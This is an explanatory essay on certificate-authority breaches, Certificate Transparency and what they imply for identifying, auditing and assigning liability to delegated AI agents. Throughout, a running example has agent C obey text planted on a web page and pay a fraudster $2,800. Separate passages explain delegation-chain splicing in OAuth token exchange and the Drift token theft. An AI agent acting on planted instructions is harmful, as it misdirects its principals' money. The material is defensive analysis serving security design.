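The server logged status requests for the false Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. Whoever held the certificate could have read those users' email and copied the login cookies that gave access to their accounts. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several people can share an address and some software never checked the certificate's status. Fox-IT later found that the intruders had controlled all eight CA servers and altered log files to hide their activity, according to SecurityWeek.

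Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar completely. DigiNotar had known about some of the false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody could establish how many existed, and attackers were using them against real people. Comodo, by contrast, had found its false certificates quickly and reported them. Other major browser makers also removed DigiNotar, which went bankrupt the same year.

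The Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services, because its own experts believed the attackers had not reached that part of the company. Mozilla agreed, but within days the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

### CNNIC's test certificate

CNNIC, a non-profit organisation under China's internet regulator, was a certificate authority (CA) in all the major root stores. In March 2015 it issued an intermediate CA certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. The certificate was for testing and valid for only 23 days, but it had no name constraint, so MCS could issue certificates for any website.

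Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) reports that MCS had no written procedures for running a CA and said CNNIC gave it no guidance on protecting the key. MCS put the key in what it considered its most secure system, a firewall that could read encrypted traffic. The firewall then signed false certificates for sites such as Google's, as had happened with TurkTrust's customer.

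CNNIC's contract allowed MCS to sign only for its own domains, and CNNIC argued that this was enough for a test. But browsers couldn't enforce that limit because it wasn't in the certificate. A name constraint there would have let browsers that checked it reject the false certificates. Agents could repeat this mistake if B's contract with C limits payments to approved suppliers but C's token doesn't.

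CNNIC (2015) denied issuing any certificate for interception and said that MCS had used its certificate only in a protected laboratory. Google also found no sign of use outside MCS's test network. Mozilla still judged CNNIC's conduct worse than that of earlier offenders such as TurkTrust, which had created two extra CAs by accident. CNNIC had created one on purpose, although its published rules did not allow for intermediate CAs run by other organizations. An audit might never have found the certificate, because the rules for CAs required them to check only a small sample of certificates each quarter.

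### Most failures are not break-ins

Serrano and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Mozilla's public bug tracker, and identified 379 incidents up to early 2019. They classified each by its cause. In 33 of the incidents, a CA issued false certificates or could have done so:

| Cause | All 379 incidents | The 33 involving false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 91 | 9 |
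| Misunderstanding or ignorance of the rules | 69 | 1 |
| Business decisions and testing | 52 | 3 |
| Individual human error | 37 | 0 |
| Poor checks on the applicant | 24 | 15 |
| Weak security controls | 15 | 5 |

Poor checks on applicants caused three times as many false-certificate incidents as weak security did. In another 52 cases, a certificate authority (CA) broke a rule through a business decision or during testing. For example, some CAs backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function.

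These figures don't measure harm, so DigiNotar's collapse counts the same as a batch of certificates with a badly formatted field. The totals also rose steeply after 2016, partly because new tools made errors easier to find. DigiCert had the most incidents (60), but it also self-reported the most (22). Serrano and colleagues found that 59 of the 77 root CAs and auditors in the study had never reported an incident themselves. A gatekeeper that only counted incidents would penalise the most open companies.

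### How browser makers came to discipline CAs

A browser needs an initial list of trusted CAs, which its maker has to choose. Over time, browser makers required CAs on their lists to meet conditions, such as undergoing regular audits and reporting security failures. The CA/Browser Forum writes many of the common rules, but it can't remove a CA. Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple each reserve the right to remove one at their discretion.

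Mozilla used this power cautiously after Trustwave admitted in 2012 that it had sold a company the means to intercept the encrypted traffic of that company's staff. There was some evidence that other CAs did the same, and punishing the first CA to admit it would have encouraged the rest to stay silent. Mozilla blocked the two certificates involved and gave every CA two months to find and revoke any similar ones.

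Ayer describes a range of penalties, to which Symantec and Entrust later added:

| Penalty | Example | Effect on certificates already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty with a deadline | Trustwave, 2012 | Ordinary certificates kept working |
| Loss of the right to issue premium certificates | TurkTrust, 2013 | Ordinary certificates kept working |
| Limits on names | ANSSI, 2013 | Those outside French domains stopped working |
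| Compulsory public logging | Symantec, 2015 | Kept working |
| Ban on new certificates | CNNIC, 2015; Entrust, 2024 | Kept working, at least for a time |
| Removal in stages | Symantec, 2017 | Stopped working on announced dates |
| Immediate removal | DigiNotar, 2011 | Stopped working |

A ban on new certificates spares customers who have done nothing wrong, but enforcing it requires knowing when the CA issued each certificate. For CNNIC, Mozilla planned to rely on each certificate's start date, which CNNIC could have falsified. Mozilla therefore asked CNNIC for a full list of its valid certificates, so that anyone who found an unlisted certificate with an old date could show that CNNIC had backdated it. This was practical for a CA with a couple of thousand certificates, but it would not have worked for WoSign, a Chinese CA that had more than 100,000 and a record of backdating.

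### Symantec and Entrust

The Symantec case was a test of whether browser makers could remove one of the largest CAs. In the early 2010s, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo together had issued about three-quarters of the certificates on the public web. In 2015, Google found that Symantec had issued more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains without their owners' permission, and required Symantec to log all new certificates publicly.

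In 2017 Ayer found over 100 more certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks. The investigation spread to Symantec's outside partners, including CrossCert in South Korea, which could approve certificates in Symantec's name. Symantec still let partners check domains, a practice Comodo had ended with its resellers after 2011, and SSLMate counts this among the reasons for Symantec's removal. Google said in March 2017 that the problem covered at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec put the number at 127. Google's complaint was that nobody could be sure what the partners had checked, which makes the exact number less important.

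Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in two stages, in April and October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which gave customers another issuer to switch to. Browser makers were able to remove a very large CA, but it took about a year and a half, which would have been far too long if an attacker had held its keys.

Entrust lost browsers' trust without any known break-in. In 2024 it found that about 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required field, but at first declined to revoke them. In June, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that November, citing years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, the former Comodo CA, in early 2025. Chrome relied on timestamps from public logs instead of the dates Entrust wrote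 in its certificates, so Entrust could not have avoided the ban by backdating them.

If a CA won't revoke certificates over a minor error, browser makers have little reason to expect it to act quickly after a serious one. That is a reason for the penalty, which may look excessive because the missing field harmed no user directly.

### Why customers did not punish bad CAs

In most markets, customers can leave a careless supplier, but this didn't work for certificate authorities (CAs). Schneier (2014), in *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption*, quotes a paper by Arnbak and colleagues that explains why. CAs can hide security failures from buyers. A breach at any CA endangers everyone, and the harm falls largely on people who never chose that CA. Browser makers can't easily remove a large CA because too many sites depend on it.

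A website owner therefore gains little from paying for better security. If a bank moves from a weak CA to a strong one, an attacker can still get a false certificate from the weak one. Yet Verisign had 63% of the market for certificates with the most thorough identity check, at about $1,000 each, while GoDaddy charged about $100 and had 5%. Buyers were paying for support and a well-known name, which also made the purchase easier to defend if something went wrong. A large CA was also a safer choice because browser makers would hesitate to remove it.

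The removal of Symantec weakens the claim that browser makers can't exclude a major CA, though its slow pace supports the worry behind it.

The incentives are somewhat better with agents. If C pays a fraudster, the firm loses the money because it is C's customer, so it has a reason to choose a careful company. But it can't easily tell how careful a company is, and A or B may choose C without consulting the firm. The firm also has less reason to care if a hijacked C harms strangers, for example by sending them fraudulent messages.

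### How an excluded issuer can return

Removing a root from the root store doesn't always end trust in the CA. CAs sometimes cross-sign, which means that one CA issues a certificate for another CA's key. This helps a new CA whose own root isn't yet in older browsers, but it also gives a removed CA another path:

1. CA X has a root in the browser and signs certificates for websites.
2. CA Y, which is also in the root store, issues a certificate for X's key.
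3. The browser's maker removes X's root.
4. A website sends its certificate from X together with Y's certificate for X.
5. The browser follows the chain from the site to X to Y and accepts it.

Mozilla's first fix for DigiNotar removed the root but left this possibility open. *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (Mozilla, 2011) describes the correction, which added DigiNotar's root and several intermediates to a list of certificates that Firefox must reject. It also blocked the intermediates for government services, which chained to the Dutch state's root instead of DigiNotar's. In 2012 Mozilla warned that if a CA let others intercept traffic, Mozilla might also remove the roots of organisations that had cross-signed that CA.

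Agent registries that recognise one another would have the same problem. If one registry drops C's company but accepts everyone on a second registry's list, C can return through the second. The first registry would have to explicitly block C's company on every path. Even that might fail if the company registered under a new name with a new key, so the registry would also need to know who owns the companies it lists.

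### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers used delegated tokens against hundreds of organisations at once. Drift, a Salesloft product, was an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses had let it read and update their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Drift stored the OAuth tokens that gave it this access.

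The attackers had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts, and Google's investigators said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the data for passwords and access keys that could open other systems. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen records and replaced them all.

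The attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's software, because their requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that each customer had approved. On 20 August, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens for a Drift email product to read a few Google accounts, and it revoked those tokens separately.

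As in the Comodo breach, customers depended on the security of a company to which somebody had delegated access. But the tokens covered only organisations that had connected Drift, while a false certificate could target any site. Okta, an identity company that used Drift, avoided a loss because it had restricted the internet addresses from which Drift's token would work. Salesforce could cut off every customer's connection at once, acting much as a browser maker does, but it could not recover the copied data or cancel the access keys found in it.

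### Who could exclude an agent company

Browser makers can exclude CAs because their software checks every certificate a user encounters. No company is in that position for agents, though several are partly in it.

Model providers can cut off a company's agents from the language model they need, whatever services those agents use. The company can get around this by switching to another provider or running an open model on its own machines. Providers also compete with their customers. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models, even though Windsurf had not harmed anyone.

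Platforms that hold data or run apps can remove an agent quickly, as Salesforce did. They can also see when one agent suddenly starts copying records from many accounts. But they can act only within their own systems, so each platform has to learn of the danger and respond separately.

Payment networks have excluded dishonest merchants and settled disputes for decades. Visa published a protocol in October 2025 under which approved agents sign their requests, so a shop can check the signature against keys that Visa lists. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register before they can make payments. Either network could stop an agent's card payments everywhere by dropping it from a list. The agent could still make bank transfers or leak documents, and a network that earns fees on every purchase may hesitate to exclude a company whose agents buy a lot.

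A public registry could cover more kinds of work. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard by one author, proposes a system that would closely copy the certificate system. A root CA would certify a CA at each company, which would issue its agents certificates that normally last an hour. Each certificate would contain a trust score from 0 to 100 that would fall over time without evidence of good behaviour. A service that demanded "elevated" trust would reject any agent with a score below 60, so an agent that had a score of 80 and lost two points an hour would be rejected after ten hours.

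Browser makers have found many penalties short of revocation by putting the limits in the browser instead of the certificate, although Sharif argues that ordinary certificates offer only a choice between valid and revoked. A score can also be misleading. C might earn a high one from thousands of simple payments and still obey the first planted text it reads, while a reliable agent's score would decay if it worked only once a month. The draft also requires the score to be in a field that software may ignore if it doesn't recognize it, so an older service could accept an agent that the score was supposed to keep out.

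States could exclude a company by law and give it a hearing in court. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on standards for agents, including how to identify them and control what they may do. These standards are voluntary, so NIST can't exclude anyone, though a platform or payment network could require companies to follow them. Direct state control carries other risks. CPJ (2015), a press-freedom group, recalls that under its own rules CNNIC took orders from a Chinese ministry, and people feared the ministry would demand false certificates. The Dutch government's mistaken assurance about DigiNotar shows that a state can also be wrong in good faith.

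The most practical arrangement for now is probably to let payment networks control who can pay and platforms control who can reach their data, with registries supplying information to both. This would leave gaps, but a mistaken decision by one gatekeeper would not shut a company out of everything.

### The dangers of a gatekeeper

One reader of Mozilla's 2011 announcement objected that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, without giving DigiNotar a fair trial or considering its innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that no certificate authority has a right to a place in Firefox and that users who disagree can choose another browser. He added that leaving DigiNotar in place would have endangered far more people than removing it did.

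The reply was stronger for Firefox than it would be for Chrome, which had about 68% of the desktop market in January 2019. A CA that Chrome rejects can't sell a useful certificate to an ordinary website, whatever other browsers do. Google also runs its own CA, so it sets conditions for its competitors. Serrano and colleagues repeat the charge about judge, jury and executioner, but they also say that nobody else was supervising CAs. They add that if only one browser maker removes a CA, its users see warnings on sites that work elsewhere, and some may switch browsers. Effective discipline therefore needs either one dominant company or several that act together, and both can abuse the power.

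Accusations of bias are also hard to settle. Wang (2015), of WoSign, complained that browser makers had removed CNNIC's root but not those of Comodo or TurkTrust, which had also issued false certificates for Google. Sleevi of Google replied by citing Mozilla's published analysis, which compared CNNIC with three earlier cases, explained the differences and set out how CNNIC could apply again. The analysis doesn't prove that Mozilla was impartial, but it let outsiders check the reasoning. They can't do that when a company excludes agents in private, under terms that let it close any account.

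Agent gatekeepers could easily adopt several of these practices: publishing their rules, giving reasons for each decision and starting with a restriction proportionate to the danger. In an emergency, they could also suspend a company for a few days while an outsider reviews the evidence. Outside review matters more here than it did for CAs because many of the likely gatekeepers sell agents themselves.

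Evidence will be harder to obtain, however. A false certificate carries the CA's signature, so anyone who finds one can show who issued it. C's payment to the fraudster looks exactly like a proper one. To decide whether C's company was careless, or whether B or the firm caused the mistake, a gatekeeper would have to know what each agent received and passed on.

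## Records of who delegated to whom

DigiNotar's records were of little use after the 2011 break-in, because its system had no entry for the false Google certificate and the intruders had altered log files. Records can therefore fail because they are missing or have been altered. Even complete and genuine records can fail because nobody reads them.

Certificate Transparency (CT), which Google engineers designed after DigiNotar's collapse, deals well with missing and altered records. It can't make anyone read them.

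### How Certificate Transparency works

CT puts website certificates in public, append-only logs. An append-only log is one whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The process has five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA prepares a near-final copy that browsers won't accept as a certificate. It sends this copy to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
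3. The CA writes these promises into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks the promises against its list of approved logs, and rejects the certificate if there are too few.
5. Monitors, which are programs that download new entries, search them for particular domain names and alert the owners.

The fourth step gives CAs a reason to take part. A CA can keep a certificate out of the logs, but Chrome and Safari have rejected unlogged new certificates since 2018, and Firefox began doing so on desktops in 2025. Chrome requires promises from at least two log operators, so that a single dishonest operator can't hide a certificate.

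To make changes detectable, the log combines its entries in a tree of hashes. With four certificates, it computes a hash for each (*h*₁ to *h*₄), hashes these in pairs, and then hashes the two results:

root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

The operator signs the root. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator only has to supply *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂), which let anyone recompute the root. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

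Even a one-bit error can make these checks fail. In 2021 a single flipped bit, possibly caused by a cosmic ray, corrupted an entry in one of DigiCert's logs. The hashes no longer matched the signed root, and DigiCert couldn't repair the entry without the change being detected, so it had to stop adding certificates to that log.

A log's operator doesn't judge whether a certificate is genuine, so it promises to log a false certificate as readily as a real one. Browsers accept the false certificate until somebody spots its entry in the log and gets the CA to revoke it.

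### Who reads the logs

In September 2015, Google found a Certificate Transparency (CT) log entry for a google.com certificate it had never requested, which began Symantec's trouble over test certificates. The next year, Facebook's monitor reported two certificates for fb.com subdomains that its security team knew nothing about. A hosting company had ordered them with the approval of another Facebook team. The log entries showed which certificate authority (CA) had issued the certificates and when, but the security team had to ask colleagues whether anyone had authorised them.

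In a worse case, Fina, a Croatian state-owned financial agency that also runs a CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. That is the numerical address of a service that the internet company Cloudflare runs to look up the addresses of websites. Somebody who impersonated the service could see which sites people were visiting or send them to the wrong ones. Cloudflare had not asked for any of the certificates. Programs that relied on Microsoft's root store would have accepted the certificates because the store included Fina's root, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari would not have.

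The entries were in public logs, but nobody publicly raised the alarm until 3 September 2025, about eighteen months after the first entry. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address while testing, and that the private keys had never left its control. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse.

Cloudflare runs CT logs and offers customers alerts about new certificates, so it was better placed than almost anyone to notice. It blamed its failure to do so on its own monitoring. The alert system didn't cover certificates for this numerical address, and Cloudflare hadn't switched it on for all its domains because it produced too many alerts to sort through.

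Agents would make the sorting harder. A bank usually knows which CAs it buys from, so an entry from any other CA stands out. The firm in the parts purchase has no such list, because it expects agent A to find specialists the firm has never heard of. If A and its subagents take on 1,110 agents, the record has 1,110 unfamiliar names. It would be more practical to alert the firm only to certain kinds of delegation, such as those that pass on a permission without narrowing it. That rule would have flagged B's delegation to C, although it would also flag many harmless ones.

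### A history that nobody signed step by step

Agents don't yet have anything like CT in general use. What they may have is the actor chain in a token. Under OAuth token exchange, whose standard is RFC 8693, the token that C uses to pay could contain these fields:

```
"sub": "the-firm",
"act": { "sub": "agent-C",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-B",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" } } }
```

The list starts with C, the current actor, and works back to A. A and B don't count in access decisions, because the standard calls earlier actors "informational only".

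The authorization server signs the token as a whole, so agent C can't edit the list of agents in it. But the server copies the entries for A and B from the token it received, and if that token came from another company's server, it has to trust that server's history. Neither A nor B has signed anything to confirm its own part. The entries also identify only the agents, not how much each was allowed to spend.

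*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up that reached the OAuth standards group in February 2026, describes how the delegation history can be false even when the server is honest. In an exchange, the server checks that the user's token and the acting agent's token are genuine, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same job.

Suppose an attacker controls B, and B has obtained a credential belonging to D, an agent that works for other customers. B could present that credential together with the firm's token. The server would then issue a properly signed token with the history firm → A → B → D, although D never worked on the purchase. The payment service would have no reason to reject the new token, and an investigator might blame D.

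The write-up describes three invented scenarios, set in a hospital, a shared software platform and a software release system, but doesn't report a test on a running system. It also cites a real flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer they came from. That flaw is related, but exploiting it didn't require combining two histories.

One defence of the standard is that services are already not supposed to rely on earlier actors. The reply in the write-up is that companies will use the history anyway, for audits, compliance reports, or checking whether a person was involved. A stronger reply is that in the write-up's example, the agent that doesn't belong is the current actor, the outermost entry, which services are supposed to rely on under the standard.

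A spliced record is less clearly false when D cooperates. If B holds the firm's token and brings in D, and D agrees, then B has delegated to D and the record is correct, though the firm may not have permitted the delegation. The record is false if D knows nothing about the job.

### Naming the next agent in advance

The write-up's first remedy is for each token to list the agents that may act next, using the optional "may_act" field, and for the server to refuse all others. In a reply on the group's mailing list, one participant agreed that there was a gap but doubted that anyone could fill in such a list. When subagents are chosen mid-task, a complete list would require predicting every possible choice and might make the token enormous. It would also prevent a trusted substitute from taking over when an agent fails.

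The reply suggested authorizing each handover separately. When A wants to use B, it would ask the server for a token naming B as its intended recipient, and the server could check its policy or ask the user first. In a later exchange, the server would compare that recipient with the agent presenting itself as the actor. It would reject D's credential because the token names B. A wouldn't need to know the whole chain, but every handover would require a request to the server first.

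Some of the write-up's other suggestions are weaker. It proposes a maximum depth of three to five agents, which would not stop the spliced chain in its own example because that chain has only two. It also suggests that the server sign a receipt for each exchange. The receipt would record the time and limits of each step, but a server that accepted two mismatched tokens would also sign a receipt for them.

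### Which agent should sign

Two drafts from June 2026 add the agents' own signatures. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of delegation records that travels in the token beside the "act" fields. Each record contains the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time, and can also include the permission granted, a readable summary and a reference to the user's original consent. No record may grant wider permission than the one before it. The draft requires the authorization server to sign every record but only recommends that the delegating agent sign too.

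With both signatures, the server can't invent a delegation by A, and A can't later deny one. Without A's signature, the investigator has to trust the server. The signature helps only those who can find A's genuine public key. Under the draft by Liu and colleagues, a service that can't find the key should treat the signature as unverifiable, so agents from unfamiliar companies would still need something like a CA to vouch for their keys.

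Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, require a signature at a different moment. In their draft, an agent joins the chain when it acts towards the next party, rather than when it receives a token, and in the "verified" versions it must sign a proof of that step. B therefore signs when it gets a token to call C, and C signs when it gets one to call the payment service. An agent can also sign an optional acknowledgement that it has accepted responsibility for a job, even if it passes nothing on.

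The difference matters for splicing:

| What happened | Nobody signs individual steps | The delegating agent signs | The acting agent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B used a copied credential of D's | The record names D | The record names D, with B's signature | B can't add D without D's private key |
| B and D worked together | The record names D | The record names D, with B's signature | The record names D, with D's signature |

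If the delegating agent, B, is hijacked, it will sign whatever the attacker wants, but its signature still gives D a defence by showing who brought D's name into the record. A signature from the acting agent protects D better. Requiring both would be best, and the extra work would be small compared with running a language model, since each agent signs with a key it already holds.

Prasad and colleagues also tie the steps together. In simplified form, if *s*ₙ is the signed proof of step *n*, the chain carries a value

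*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ)

Removing or replacing B's step would change every later value, much as changing an entry alters the root of a CT log. But the token carries only this short value, not the proofs behind it, so an investigator can see what B signed only if somebody kept it.

Neither draft handles every form of delegation. The draft by Liu and colleagues covers only a single line of agents and leaves for later the case where two paths lead to the same agent, as when C works for the firm through both B and F. The draft by Prasad and colleagues lets a chain branch, but each token shows only its own branch. Neither draft can record influence that one agent has on another without a token, as when B follows C's advice but pays using its own permission.

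### AUDIT, a proposal for the whole story

Even a perfect actor chain covers only the handovers between agents. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) want to connect those handovers to what the user asked for and what happened in the end. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part. The user wants a refund but can't tell which agent went wrong.

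Their design has four kinds of record, here applied to the parts purchase:

| Record | What it covers | In the parts purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, answers and approvals | The firm's order to A |
| Delegation | Who gave which permission to whom | The grants from A to B and from B to C |
| Authorization transition | Changes in a permission, such as approval, revocation or expiry | The end of B's permission on Wednesday |
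| Action | What a service received and did | The payment service's entry for $2,800 |

Each party records its own part. The records share an identifier for the whole job, and each refers to the event before it, so an auditor can later put them in order. The payment service records the request it received, independently of C's record of what it sent, so the auditor can compare the two.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want someone other than the agent's operator to keep the records, because outsiders have little reason to believe an agent's log of itself. Attestation can also support a record by providing signed evidence of its origin, such as what software was running and how it was configured. A receipt from an append-only log, as in Certificate Transparency, proves that the record existed at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. In a simpler arrangement, each agent keeps its own records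 and sends copies to the agents it deals with. B could still alter its own copy, but it would no longer match A's.

The architecture doesn't cover services that refuse to record what they did, or cases where all the operators conspire. It also doesn't check whether the language model behind an agent pursues the right aims. It works only after the event, so it wouldn't have stopped the $2,800 payment. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the plan, asked for guidance on chains where one hop uses a browser cookie or an API key (a fixed password for software) instead of OAuth. At such a hop, there may be no token to carry the job's identifier.

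The proposal, called AUDIT, has had a slow start at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session to form a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, and its public history of the request gives no reason. A session still took place in San Francisco in November. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and reserved half an hour for the scope and charter, followed by ten minutes of questions to the participants. The architecture, last revised in September, is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and its example records use placeholder field names. Companies that need comparable records soon will have to agree on a format among themselves.

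### What the records reveal about people

Flanagan, who followed the November meetings, worries about the privacy of people who use agents. A web history might show that someone looked at several airlines. An agent's instructions could show that the same person needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain sum and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single service needs all of these details, but records that link every step of a job would make it possible to combine them. Flanagan notes that identifying software as an agent needn't identify its user, but the information that agents exchange to establish trust might.

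Kühlewind and Birkholz concede much of this about their own design. Even with the contents hidden, each company can learn from a shared identifier that a larger job exists and roughly how big it is. The list of earlier agents shows who took part, and the references between records reveal the job's structure. They point out that operators of existing tracing systems routinely use such data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it to scout targets. In the parts purchase, the payment service could learn that the firm buys through A, and a competitor of A might pay for that information.

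Certificate Transparency (CT) had a milder version of this problem. Its logs publish the name of every site that gets a certificate, including the names of internal systems and unannounced products. A proposal to let certificate authorities hide part of a name never became a standard. This was tolerable because most certificates are for sites that want visitors, but few companies would want to publish a list of their suppliers' agents.

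The main answer in the drafts is partial disclosure. Prasad and colleagues offer three levels: a service sees the whole chain, a subset that the authorization server picks, or only the current agent. The signed proofs can exist at every level, so an auditor may later verify steps that the payment service never saw. But a service can't apply a rule about something hidden from it. If the payment service accepts orders only when an approved buyer such as A took part, it has to see A in the chain.

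Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest other measures. A log can store just a hash of each conversation, while the company that produced the text keeps it. When one company passes a job to another, it can replace its list of agents with a meaningless code and keep the key. It can also encrypt the job's identifier so that only certain auditors can read it. Each measure has a weakness. The hash, for example, still reveals that something happened at a certain time, and if the hidden text is short and predictable, such as an amount and an account number, an outsider might guess it and check the guess against the hash. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents outsiders from checking guesses this way.

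Hiding steps also makes fraud easier to conceal unless the record marks the gap. The splicing write-up argues that when a step is redacted, the record should keep a signed statement that something was there. With plain "act" fields, an investigator can't tell a history that a company shortened for privacy from one that an attacker made up.

Partial disclosure answers Flanagan's objection for the services along the delegation chain, but less fully for whoever hides the information. An authorization server that chooses what each service may see must see everything itself, as must an auditor who holds all the keys. Either could piece the information together, which is the risk Flanagan asks about, and this makes them attractive targets for thieves and for governments with a court order.

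Privacy also makes monitoring harder. A stranger could report Fina's certificates because anybody could read the log. If a log of delegations held only hashes and codes, strangers couldn't spot problems in it, and only the firm and the few auditors it let in could monitor it. That is probably the right tradeoff for most purchases, since a stranger would rarely know whether B ought to have hired C. But the firm then has to budget for a person or program to read the records.

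### The parts purchase with a perfect record

Suppose the firm, the three agents' operators and the payment service have each recorded their part, every agent has signed its own step, and an append-only log holds the hashes. After the $2,800 has gone, an investigator can use these records to establish who granted what at each hop, that C's key signed the payment order, that the order was within every limit, and which account received the money. B's operator can't deny hiring C, and C's operator can't claim that some other agent sent the order.

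The investigator still doesn't know why C paid. If C's operator kept a copy of the page C read, the planted text will be in it, even if the fraudster has since changed the page. But the text may not have caused the payment. C might have picked the account because it came first in a list of search results, or because B's message described the supplier badly. Any reasoning the model wrote down is a clue, though models can leave out what influenced them.

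The operator could get more convincing evidence by running C again from the moment before it opened the page, a hundred times with the planted text and a hundred times without it. If C paid the fraudster in 60 of the first hundred runs and in none of the second, the text was almost certainly the cause. The test requires the exact model version, its instructions and everything else it had read, and none of that is in the delegation chain. If the model's provider has since withdrawn that version, nobody can run the test. The operator would also need many more runs to detect the effect of a text that works only once in fifty tries.

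Even a clear result wouldn't settle who was at fault. C followed a stranger's instructions, but C's operator may say that every agent of this kind sometimes does, and that B should have sent a verified account number. B's operator may say that it hired a payment specialist so that it wouldn't have to check payments. The firm told A to buy parts and may never have said who should confirm that the supplier was real. The records would show that nobody made that check, and they could serve as evidence in a lawsuit, but they can't show whose job it was if nobody had assigned it.

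## Who answers for a loss

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. After the parts purchase, an investigator can prove that C paid the fraudster and that nobody confirmed the supplier was real. But that evidence can't settle a claim until it is clear what each company owed the others.

### Cause, fault and payment

A company causes a loss if the loss would not have happened without its actions. By that test, almost everyone in the chain caused this loss, since C sent the money, B hired C, A hired B and the firm gave A the job. A company is at fault if it took less care than it should have, and it is liable if the law requires it to pay.

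An employer usually has to pay for the damage a careless employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An insurer pays for losses it didn't cause. But a careless company may pay very little because its contract limits what it owes.

The fraudster caused the loss, is at fault and owes the firm $2,800. If nobody can find the fraudster, somebody honest has to bear the loss. Suppose the firm rents agent A from an outside company, so that A, B and C each have a different operator.

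### What certificate authorities agreed to pay

CAs sold trust but promised very little money if it failed. The CA/Browser Forum's basic rules let a CA that has followed them disclaim liability altogether. A CA that has broken them may still limit its liability, as long as it publishes the limits. CAs put these limits in their contracts with website owners and in "relying party agreements" that supposedly cover anyone who visits a site. Few visitors know these agreements exist. The agreements commonly require the visitor to check whether the certificate has been revoked, but no mobile browser did this in the 2015 tests.

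Before issuing an extended-validation (EV) certificate, a CA also checks the legal identity of the site's owner. The Forum's guidelines don't let the CA cap its liability for each EV certificate below $2,000 per customer or relying party. Verisign charged about $1,000 for one, so the lowest cap allowed for a website owner was only about twice the price. The claimant also has to prove the loss.

The Forum was much stricter about delegation. A CA that lets another company do its checks remains fully responsible for them. A root CA is likewise responsible for the intermediate CAs beneath it, including their liabilities. Most CAs must also compensate browser makers for claims that arise from their certificates. Browser makers could demand this protection because they could exclude a CA. Ordinary users had no such leverage, and a root CA could owe them nothing even though it was responsible for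 the CAs beneath it.

European law tried to improve the user's position. In *Certificate Authority Collapse*, Arnbak and van Eijk wrote that the web's certificate system was largely unregulated worldwide when the European Commission proposed new rules in June 2012. The proposal led to the 2014 eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services, which covers certificate authorities. Under Article 13, a provider is liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by breaking its duties under the regulation. The claimant normally has to prove negligence, but if a national supervisor has granted the provider the higher legal status of "qualified", the law presumes negligence and the provider has to disprove it.

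The claimant must still prove the breach, the damage and the link between them. Most website certificates are also not qualified ones. A provider can avoid liability for uses beyond a stated limit, but only if it told its customers about the limit in advance and third parties can recognise it. That condition would suit agents. If C's token shows a $3,000 limit, a payment service that accepts an order for $5,000 shouldn't be able to blame C's operator for the excess. A limit that appears only in B's private contract with C would not protect C's operator in this way.

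### Who paid for DigiNotar

The break-in at DigiNotar showed that a claim against a certificate authority can be worth little, because the authority may go bankrupt. The American company VASCO bought DigiNotar in January 2011 for about $13 million and lost its investment when DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. The Dutch government spent public money to keep DigiNotar's services running and replace certificates, and DigiNotar's other customers had to buy new ones elsewhere. Nobody is known to have compensated the people in Iran whose email the attackers could read.

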